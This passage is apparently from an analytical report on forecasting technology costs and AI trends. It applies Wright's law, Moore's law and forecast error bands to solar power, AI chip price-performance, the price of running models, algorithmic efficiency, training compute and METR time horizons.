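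Integrated assessment models, the large models of energy, the economy and the climate that climate policy relies on, did even worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implies a fall of about 23%, while costs fell by about 80%. The modellers call these figures projections rather than forecasts, but governments use them for planning.

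One cause of the errors was that modellers assumed solar costs would never fall below a certain level, called a floor cost. In 2014, one version of the POLES model had a floor of $2,626 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, when the global average was already $2,393. In 2017, the GCAM model had a floor of $1,995, when the average was $1,432. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for such floors. In 2010, researchers published a forecast that used Wright's law without a floor, and it was far closer to solar costs in 2020 than any of the energy models' projections from that time.

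Simple laws need a cost record, which new technologies lack. Experts may still be useful for these technologies if they rate the technology's characteristics instead of predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising. They then looked up the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

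### Error bands for an energy transition

Way and colleagues used error estimates of this kind to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. They mainly used the version of Wright's law with random yearly shocks that Lafond and colleagues had tested. For solar electricity, they estimated the exponent w at 0.319 (standard error 0.043), which corresponds to a learning rate of 20%. They simulated many possible futures to account for both uncertainty about w and the accumulation of shocks.

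Hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries were reasonably accurate, with most later costs falling inside the 95% bands. Hindcasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but their bands were wide because the record was short and erratic. As in earlier tests of Wright's law, the researchers used the actual production figures for the years they were forecasting.

If clean energy replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, the 95% band for the cost of solar electricity in that year runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 20. Even the upper end is below the 2020 cost of $57. Way and colleagues estimated about an 80% chance that the whole energy system would cost less under this fast transition than if fossil fuel use continued. A wide error band can therefore still support a decision if most of it is on one side of the alternative's cost.

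The 80% figure depends on several assumptions that the simulations hold fixed. The researchers chose the production paths instead of forecasting them, so the bands leave out uncertainty about production. For Wright's law, they used an autocorrelation of 0.19, which Lafond and colleagues had found suitable for about 50 technologies. With 0.63, the value that fits errors under Moore's law, the accumulated shocks would spread about 18% more widely.

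The form of the law is another source of error. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, shows that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ materially, depending on whether the forecaster assumes that experience with one design, region or part of a project lowers the cost of the others. Volatility measured under one of these assumptions doesn't include the risk that the assumption is wrong.

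### What leaving out stagnant technologies does

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar, onshore gas pipelines and nuclear power. They wanted to study technologies that improve and were open about this choice, but they selected on the full record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A product that got cheaper for ten years and then stagnated might fail their test, which would also remove its overly optimistic forecasts from the sample.

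The formula does not require costs to fall. It should also work for stagnant technologies, provided that the forecaster includes all of them, even those that happen to be getting more expensive. It becomes less reliable when people forecast only the technologies that seem to be improving.

Suppose many technologies have costs with no drift and a volatility of 0.10. Over five yearly changes, half of them will get cheaper by luck, with the logarithm of cost falling by an average of about 0.036 a year. Extending those trends for ten years gives forecasts that are too low by an average of 0.36 in logarithms, or a factor of 1.4. The formula gives the right typical size of error for the whole group, but it treats errors in both directions as equally likely, while most forecasts for the technologies that got cheaper will be too low.

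The true tendency to overpredict progress is therefore probably larger than the slight one Farmer and Lafond measured. They checked that their results held when they randomly removed half of the 53 technologies that had passed the test, but this check cannot show the effect of leaving out the other 13.

The selection also affects the link between drift and volatility. A slow technology with large price swings cannot pass the test unless its record is very long. Corn had a drift of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, about five times the fitted value, and onshore gas pipelines had the same drift with a volatility of 0.14. Including such products would weaken the link among slow technologies. It would not add any technologies that improved quickly and steadily, so the warning about fast technologies still holds.

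Way and colleagues state that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. In their data on American manufactured products from 1958 to 2011, price changes cluster around zero, though a few exceptions, such as computer electronics, fell by as much as 16% a year. They therefore use different models for technologies that get steadily cheaper and those that don't. In their simulations, coal, oil and gas prices tend to return to a long-run average, while solar and wind costs follow Wright's law. Nuclear power's costs had risen with experience, but they assumed roughly constant costs to avoid being unfair to it. Their error bands do not include the chance of putting a technology in the wrong group.

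This chance depends heavily on the length of the record. With 33 yearly changes, solar's drift of 0.10 was almost four times its standard error if shocks are independent, so luck was a very unlikely explanation. With the same drift and volatility but only five yearly changes, the drift would be 1.5 times its standard error. A stagnant technology would look at least that good about one time in ten, and because so many technologies are stagnant, they could make up a large share of those that appear to be improving on such short records. The fast technology in the example is less likely to be stagnant, since its drift is three times its standard error even after five changes. A forecaster can be fairly confident that its costs are falling, but not about how far they will fall in ten years.

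## What carries over to computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Researchers tested the progress laws mostly on unit costs, so their results apply most directly to three AI trends that also track the money or compute needed for a fixed result: the price of a given amount of chip performance, the price of running a model at a fixed quality, and the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency. The total compute used to train a model is different because it is a quantity the developer decides to buy, as a power company decides how many solar panels to install.

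The hindcasts provide little evidence of how accurately anyone can forecast a quantity, because researchers tested Wright's law using the true production figures. Extending the trend in training compute to 2030 means forecasting a quantity, which those tests did not involve.

The table below gives recent rates. The rates for chips and training compute come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The running prices come from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), and the efficiency rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

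| Trend | Type | Yearly change | Yearly change in logarithms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | Unit cost | Rises 1.49-fold | 0.40 | 2023–2025 |
| Price of running a model at a fixed test score | Unit cost | Falls 5- to 10-fold | 1.6–2.3 | April 2024–November 2025 |
| Compute needed for fixed performance | Unit cost | Falls 2.8-fold | 1.0 | 2012–2023 |
| Training compute of leading language models | Quantity | Rises 5-fold | 1.6 | Since 2020 |
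| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Quantity | Rises 2.5-fold | 0.9 | Since 2024 |

### What drives the growth of training compute

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. In natural logarithms, spending adds 1.25 a year and better chips add 0.40, so about three-quarters of the growth in compute comes from spending and the rest from cheaper computing.

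Together the two factors give growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured 5-fold and within Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The close match is partly luck, because the chip figure covers only three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes an older Epoch AI estimate of about 1.3-fold a year for hardware, which would give 4.6-fold growth.

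Growth in training compute can also be split into physical parts. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips accounts for 40% of the growth among the ten largest models and 48% among the five largest. The rest comes mainly from more powerful chips and longer training runs. According to Epoch AI, runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but that would cost more.

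Each factor needs a different kind of forecast. Operations per dollar is the inverse of a unit cost, so either Moore's law or Wright's law could apply. Run length has an economic limit. Spending depends on revenue and on what investors will lend, which no progress law covers.

AI companies' spending on computing cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Four more years at Anthropic's growth rate would bring its spending to about $10 trillion a year, almost 9% of what the world produced in 2023.

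Cloud companies are also close to the limit of what they can pay for from current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow to spend more, but growth in spending would then depend on lenders.

The leading developers have expanded faster than the chip industry because they use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects their share to grow much larger within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. That production is growing 2.5-fold a year, and total capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

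A 2023 forecasting model by Epoch AI includes a budget limit explicitly. If spending would otherwise be v and the limit is l, the model sets actual spending to

l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

Spending stays close to v while v is far below the limit l, then levels off at l. The modellers set the limit for one training run at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, which was $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year from their estimate of $61 million for the largest run of 2023, it would reach the lower figure in 2027 and the upper one in 2031. The limit therefore matters for almost any forecast to 2030, but nobody knows it to within a factor of ten.

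Spending is also the larger source of uncertainty. At current rates, over five years spending would rise 525-fold and chip performance per dollar 7.3-fold, so training compute would rise about 3,900-fold. If spending instead grew 1.9-fold a year, which is half the current rate on a logarithmic scale, training compute would rise only about 170-fold.

### Chip performance per dollar in 2030

Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%.

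Chips bought in 2024 were on average 23% better value than those bought in 2023. The improvement in 2025 was much larger, at 91%, because buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. In natural logarithms, these changes are 0.21 and 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Two changes are far too few to estimate volatility, but 0.31 is within the range of 0.26 to 0.32 expected for a technology improving this fast, based on the pattern Farmer and Lafond found across 53 technologies.

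Comparing two Nvidia chips gives a longer record. The GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years. The error formula estimates drift from only the first and last observations, so we can treat the comparison as a record of nine yearly changes, although it covers only two chips and not everything buyers bought.

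A five-year forecast from the end of 2025 then assumes a constant drift of 0.40, a volatility of 0.3, and θ = 0.63, the value for the carry-over of shocks that best matched past errors.

- τ + τ²/m = 5 + 25/9 = 7.8
- The expression in square brackets is 2.52 × 7.8 − 1.26 = 18.3.
- Dividing by 1.397 and multiplying by 0.3² gives a variance of 1.18.
- The standard deviation is 1.09, which is a factor of 3.0.

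The central forecast is that a dollar will buy 7.3 times as much performance in 2030 as at the end of 2025. One standard deviation is a factor of 3.0 in either direction, which gives a range of 2.5 to 22 times. Using only the two yearly changes from the sales data would raise that factor to 4.4 and widen the range to 1.7 to 32 times.

The bands don't account for some problems with the data. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips, which include a high profit margin, but something closer to production cost for Google's and Amazon's. Stronger competition could lower Nvidia's prices without any technical progress, and a shift in sales towards Google's chips would raise the average partly because the series values them at closer to cost.

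The unit of performance has changed too. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that switching to shorter, less precise numbers doesn't automatically count as progress. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers and warns that modern training usually relies on faster, lower-precision calculations. Neither measure covers memory or the links between chips, which also affect how quickly a model runs. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes both, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

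### The price of running a model

The price of running a model depends even more on the choice of unit. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Prices for the most advanced models followed no exponential trend. But a cheap model in 2026 is usually better than a cheap model in 2023, so their tokens are not the same product.

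In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues instead priced a fixed level of performance. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by the price per token. They then regressed the logarithm of this cost on the date and the model's score:

log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × (date) + noise

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. For models that offered the best combinations of price and score, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on tests of science and mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it used only 19 models.

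Earlier work had found prices falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. The lower result comes partly from counting all the tokens, since newer reasoning models often cost less per token but generate many more tokens before answering. The rate of decline also varied with quality. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

To isolate algorithmic progress, the researchers looked at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so sellers have little room for large margins. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers found that the price of a fixed level of quality still fell about 3-fold a year. The cost of running the best available model, however, rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A buyer who always wants the best model therefore pays more each year, even though every fixed level of quality gets cheaper.

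### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have to infer the compute needed for fixed performance from models that differ in size, date and quality, whereas a manufacturer can record hours of labour directly. The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compares 231 models by how well they predict text. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2012 to 2023, this amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold.

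As with Wright's law and Moore's law, the main difficulty is separating two factors that changed together. Newer models have both better algorithms and more compute, so the data don't clearly show which of the two improved performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them using families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes.

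They first used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed

C = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Within one model family b is constant, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. For the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

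The result is very sensitive to k. When k is low, more compute brings only a small gain in capability, so better algorithms must account for most of the progress. The first two Llama families gave rates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 had a lower k and gave 20-fold. The full range was 1- to 50-fold. When the researchers followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9-fold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

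Other methods widen the range further. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that has so far matched each level of capability, so it measures how little compute later developers need to match what others have already achieved. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a 3.5-fold gain a year.

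*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three sources with halving times between six and eight months: the 231-model study, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and the estimate from running prices. Only the first measures training compute, so the similar halving times are weaker evidence than they appear. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

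### Gains that depend on scale

All the estimates so far give one efficiency figure per year, which implies that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period.

Most innovations helped only a little. Several changes that should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain produced only a 7.9-fold gain when combined. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

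They found a much larger effect when they compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

This happens when the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The compute the old design needs to match the new one then grows faster than C itself, so the gain in efficiency follows

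gain = constant × C^δ

where δ is positive. Developers who use the same new design every year will appear to make steady algorithmic progress as long as their training runs keep growing.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 2023 levels of compute and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to the transformer and a later correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs.

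The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. The researchers considered a series of modern transformers trained with 4.1 times as much compute each year, all using an extra technique that doubles their efficiency. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

These figures imply a δ of about 0.35. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, efficiency relative to the LSTM rises about 1.8-fold a year. If compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold. A forecast that assumes a constant yearly rate would miss this slowdown, just as Moore's law misses a slowdown in solar production.

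Forecasters also risk counting the same progress twice. They might predict the benefit of a larger training run from the scaling curve of today's transformers, then multiply by a historical efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year. But part of that historical gain is the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, and the transformer's own curve already includes that advantage.

A serious weakness in the evidence for scale dependence is that it extrapolates from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs about a million times larger than those where the fitted curves begin. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result considerably, and better tuning might have improved the LSTM. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for scale dependence and assumed there was none. Compute growth probably contributed to past efficiency gains, but the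 88% estimate is too precise to rely on.

### Algorithmic efficiency in 2030

The error formula can also be applied to the halving time of eight months, which corresponds to a drift of 1.04. The record from 2012 to 2023 contains 11 yearly changes. The halving time comes from a regression across many models, so there is no yearly series for measuring volatility. For this drift, Farmer and Lafond's straight line gives a volatility of about 0.8, and their curve gives about 0.5.

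If the drift stays constant, the compute needed for fixed performance would fall 180-fold between 2025 and 2030. One standard deviation is a factor of 6 with the lower volatility and 17 with the higher one. With the higher volatility, a fall of anywhere from 11-fold to 3,000-fold is within one standard deviation.

Estimates of how fast efficiency has been improving differ by even more than the width of this band. The next table extends each central estimate for five years.

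| Source of the yearly rate | Fall in compute needed each year | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1-fold | 41-fold |
| The 231-model study | 2.8-fold | 180-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 530-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
| MIRI, catching up | 60-fold | 780-million-fold |

The last figure is implausible as a forecast, which shows that a short-lived rate of catching up is a poor basis for predicting 2030. The highest and lowest of the other figures still differ by a factor of 190. In the hindcasts, researchers knew a technology's past costs and were uncertain only about its future. Past progress in algorithmic efficiency is itself uncertain, and the formula does not account for that uncertainty.

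### What would count as experience

For chips, the natural measure of experience is the total computing power that manufacturers have sold. Epoch AI's quarterly table allows a rough calculation of the learning rate. Between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024, the total sold since the start of 2023 rose 4.8-fold and performance per dollar rose 44%, which gives a learning rate of 15%. Over the following year, the total rose only 3.5-fold but performance per dollar rose about 80%, which gives a learning rate of 28%.

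Chips' performance per dollar improved faster while cumulative production grew more slowly, the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. This is weak evidence against the law, because one new generation of chips caused most of the change and the production total excludes chips sold before 2023. Over both years, the learning rate was 21%, close to that of solar panels. If that rate held and chip production grew only 1.5-fold a year, performance per dollar would eventually improve by about 15% a year under Wright's law, compared with 49% under Moore's law.

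For the price of running models, experience could be measured by the number of tokens companies have served, since operators may learn to use their chips more efficiently. For algorithmic efficiency, the number of experiments researchers have run is a more plausible measure, because serving a chatbot to more customers doesn't obviously teach anyone how to train the next model with less compute. Experiments vary greatly in size, so the compute used for research may be a better measure than their number.

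Whitfill and colleagues build their model on research compute. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments each year, they assume

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes the returns to running more experiments at once. When λ is 1, solving the equation gives efficiency proportional to X^(1/β), where X is all the experimental compute used so far. This is Wright's law with research compute as the measure of experience. The model assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits progress. If the model included both as inputs, progress would depend on a weighted average of their growth rates.

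Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, with some guesswork about which chips the company used and what it paid. Research may account for much of a developer's compute. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 was used for neither serving users nor training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* added estimates of how five large developers divide their compute between research, training and serving users.

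None of these studies uses the data to compare how well a time law and an experience law hindcast efficiency. For now, such a test would probably favor neither law. OpenAI's compute grew nearly exponentially, so by Sahal's identity any steadily improving measure of efficiency would appear to follow Wright's law. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, which would make a test more informative.

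### Whether AI belongs with earlier technologies

The case for applying the error formula to AI is that the type of technology mattered little in the hindcasts. After Farmer and Lafond divided forecast errors by each technology's volatility, the errors for products as different as milk and memory chips fitted a single distribution. Forecast errors for an AI trend should fit it too if the trend is a unit cost, unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise.

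This argument is strong for AI chips. Transistors, DRAM and hard disks are in the collection, and their costs fell by 0.45 to 0.58 log units a year, a little faster than the 0.40 for AI chips. AI chips also consist largely of transistors and memory, so they are more a continuation of the old data than a new case.

There is also no better source of error estimates than past technology forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that trends in compute carry predictive information because they follow from hardware economics. But they also find that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show how reliable its methods are. Until it has more, the errors in forecasts of past technologies are a more defensible guide than a forecaster's own confidence.

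The objection that the records are short is the easiest to answer, because the formula widens the error band when there are few yearly changes. But the formula can't compensate for a record that covers only an unusual period. The running prices span 19 months, during which reasoning models first appeared and competition increased.

Changing units are a more serious problem, though not one unique to AI. Farmer and Lafond consider electricity a good case, because a kilowatt-hour stays the same, and television sets a bad one, because their quality rose greatly. They kept products like televisions in the sample and thought better units would have made forecasts more accurate, so their error estimates include some of the error from changing units. A benchmark score is probably a worse unit than a television, because developers can train models to do well on a particular test without improving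 them equally at other work.

The strongest reason to doubt that algorithmic efficiency and running prices belong with the 53 technologies is how fast they improve. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53, improved by 0.84 log units a year. The rates for algorithmic efficiency start at about that level and most are higher, while running prices fell by 1.6 to 2.3 log units a year. Applying volatility estimates from the 53 technologies is therefore an extrapolation, and at the fast end those estimates depend heavily on DNA sequencing.

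People also pay more attention to fast trends, which creates the same bias as testing only technologies that improved. In the running-price data, the decline was almost twice as large for the models with the best combinations of price and score as for all models. Some of those models probably led because of temporary discounts or a good match with one test, so their rate of decline is likely to overstate how quickly prices will fall over the next five years.

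## Whether progress stays exponential

The forecasts for chips and algorithmic efficiency in 2030 extend a constant yearly rate of improvement. Their error bands allow for random shocks and errors in estimating the rate, but not for a lasting change in the rate itself. Some forecasters expect AI progress to level off as it approaches a limit, and others expect it to keep speeding up.

### Three curves that start alike

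Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. An S-curve looks almost exponential at first, but its percentage growth shrinks as it approaches a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve, or sigmoid:

Q(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the yearly increase is largest. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling on that date. Growth is faster than exponential if the yearly percentage increase keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

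The table shows an example of each curve. All three start at 10 and reach 40 in year four.

| Year | S-curve with a ceiling of 200 | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 109 | 160 | 232 |
| 10 | 144 | 320 | 694 |

For the first four years, the S-curve and the accelerating curve stay within 4% of the exponential. Solar costs typically depart from their trend by about 15% a year, so a researcher with data that noisy could not tell the curves apart. By year ten, the forecasts differ by a factor of almost five. The accelerating curve reaches infinity shortly after year 21, so it cannot describe real progress for that long.

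### Computing over more than a century

The longest records of computing show that progress sped up. In a 2007 study, Nordhaus found that performance had improved since manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison, with a sharp acceleration around the Second World War. A 2011 paper by Nagy, Farmer and two co-authors examined six long series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant exponential rate in all six, but could not reject growth with ever shorter doubling times.

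These two findings support different forecasts. A single break suggests that electronic machines improved faster than the mechanical ones they replaced, and that progress was roughly exponential before and after the change. If so, progress should not accelerate again until another new kind of machine arrives. Continuously shrinking doubling times would instead imply that progress will keep accelerating. Neither finding contradicts the fairly stable rates that Farmer and Lafond observed, because most of their records cover only a few decades.

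### Why fitted S-curves level off too soon

S-curves are most common in studies of how many people or firms adopt a technology. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, investigates why these curves so often underestimate later growth. Over a short period, fast early growth towards a low ceiling produces nearly the same data as slower growth towards a high one.

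To measure the resulting error, Wagenvoort simulated 50 yearly observations of a logistic curve with a known ceiling, added small random noise and fitted a logistic curve to the data. He repeated this 10,000 times for each stage of adoption. When the data ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true value, and half of the estimates fell between 20% and 55%. The estimated inflection point was about three years too early. The bias persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve, although the estimates of the early growth rate were accurate throughout.

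Nonlinear least squares, a common way of fitting these curves, gave a closer median estimate, at about 70% of the true ceiling, but its estimates were more spread out. The middle half ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times as high as it. These simulations assume that a ceiling exists. They show that early data are a poor guide to its height, but they don't show that every growing technology has a high ceiling.

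Wagenvoort also compiled 120 histories of technology adoption, some going back centuries, and compared several S-shaped curves. The most accurate on unseen data was an asymmetric curve, in which

growth rate of Q = k × (1 − (Q/L)^β)

With β equal to 1, this is the logistic curve. A β of about 2/3 fitted the histories best. With that value, the yearly increase peaks when a technology reaches 46% of its ceiling instead of 50%, and the technology approaches the ceiling more gradually. The curve explained nearly 95% of the variation across technologies. But Wagenvoort kept only histories that covered a complete S-curve, so they cannot show how often a technology stalls early or keeps growing without levelling off.

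Adoption has a ceiling because a market has a limited number of buyers, but unit cost can keep falling after everyone owns the product. Forecasting cost with Wright's law requires a forecast of production, which an adoption curve can supply. Wagenvoort's median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. If experience is roughly proportional to the solar energy in use, and the exponent in Wright's law is 0.38, the two ends of this range imply costs that differ by a factor of 3.9. Errors in Wright's law itself add to this uncertainty.

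AI capability is more like a technology's performance than its adoption, because the number of customers doesn't limit how good a model can be. The adoption histories are therefore weak evidence that capability will level off. They are better evidence that an S-curve fitted to a few years of AI data will probably put the ceiling too low, if there is one.

### The METR time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as the length of task a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them automatically. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

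probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% METR time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

The METR time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on its own. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

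METR first estimated in March 2025 that the 50% METR time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The following January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends strongly on the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth over three years at the revised rate |
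|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 330-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 5,300-fold |

Some of the faster growth in the revised estimates comes from the new tasks. They lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. But the doubling time also shortens in later periods with the original tasks, so the revision cannot explain all of the acceleration.

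Not everyone thought the trend was this fast at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year and 185 for 2024. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

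### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses the statistical method that Ho and colleagues developed for their estimates of algorithmic efficiency. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can compare an old model and a new one that have no test in common.

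In the 2025 data, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. This is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Capability also predicted the METR time horizon fairly well:

METR time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A rise of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the METR time horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the METR time horizon are nearly the same trend.

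### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported the closest thing yet to a hindcast of AI capability. It tested eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the 50% METR time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark. In the table, y is the measure and t is the time in years.

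| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a change of pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a single break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
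| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | Rapid acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at a finite date |

The test uses the logarithm of the METR time horizon, so a single straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially. The exponential curve means that the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

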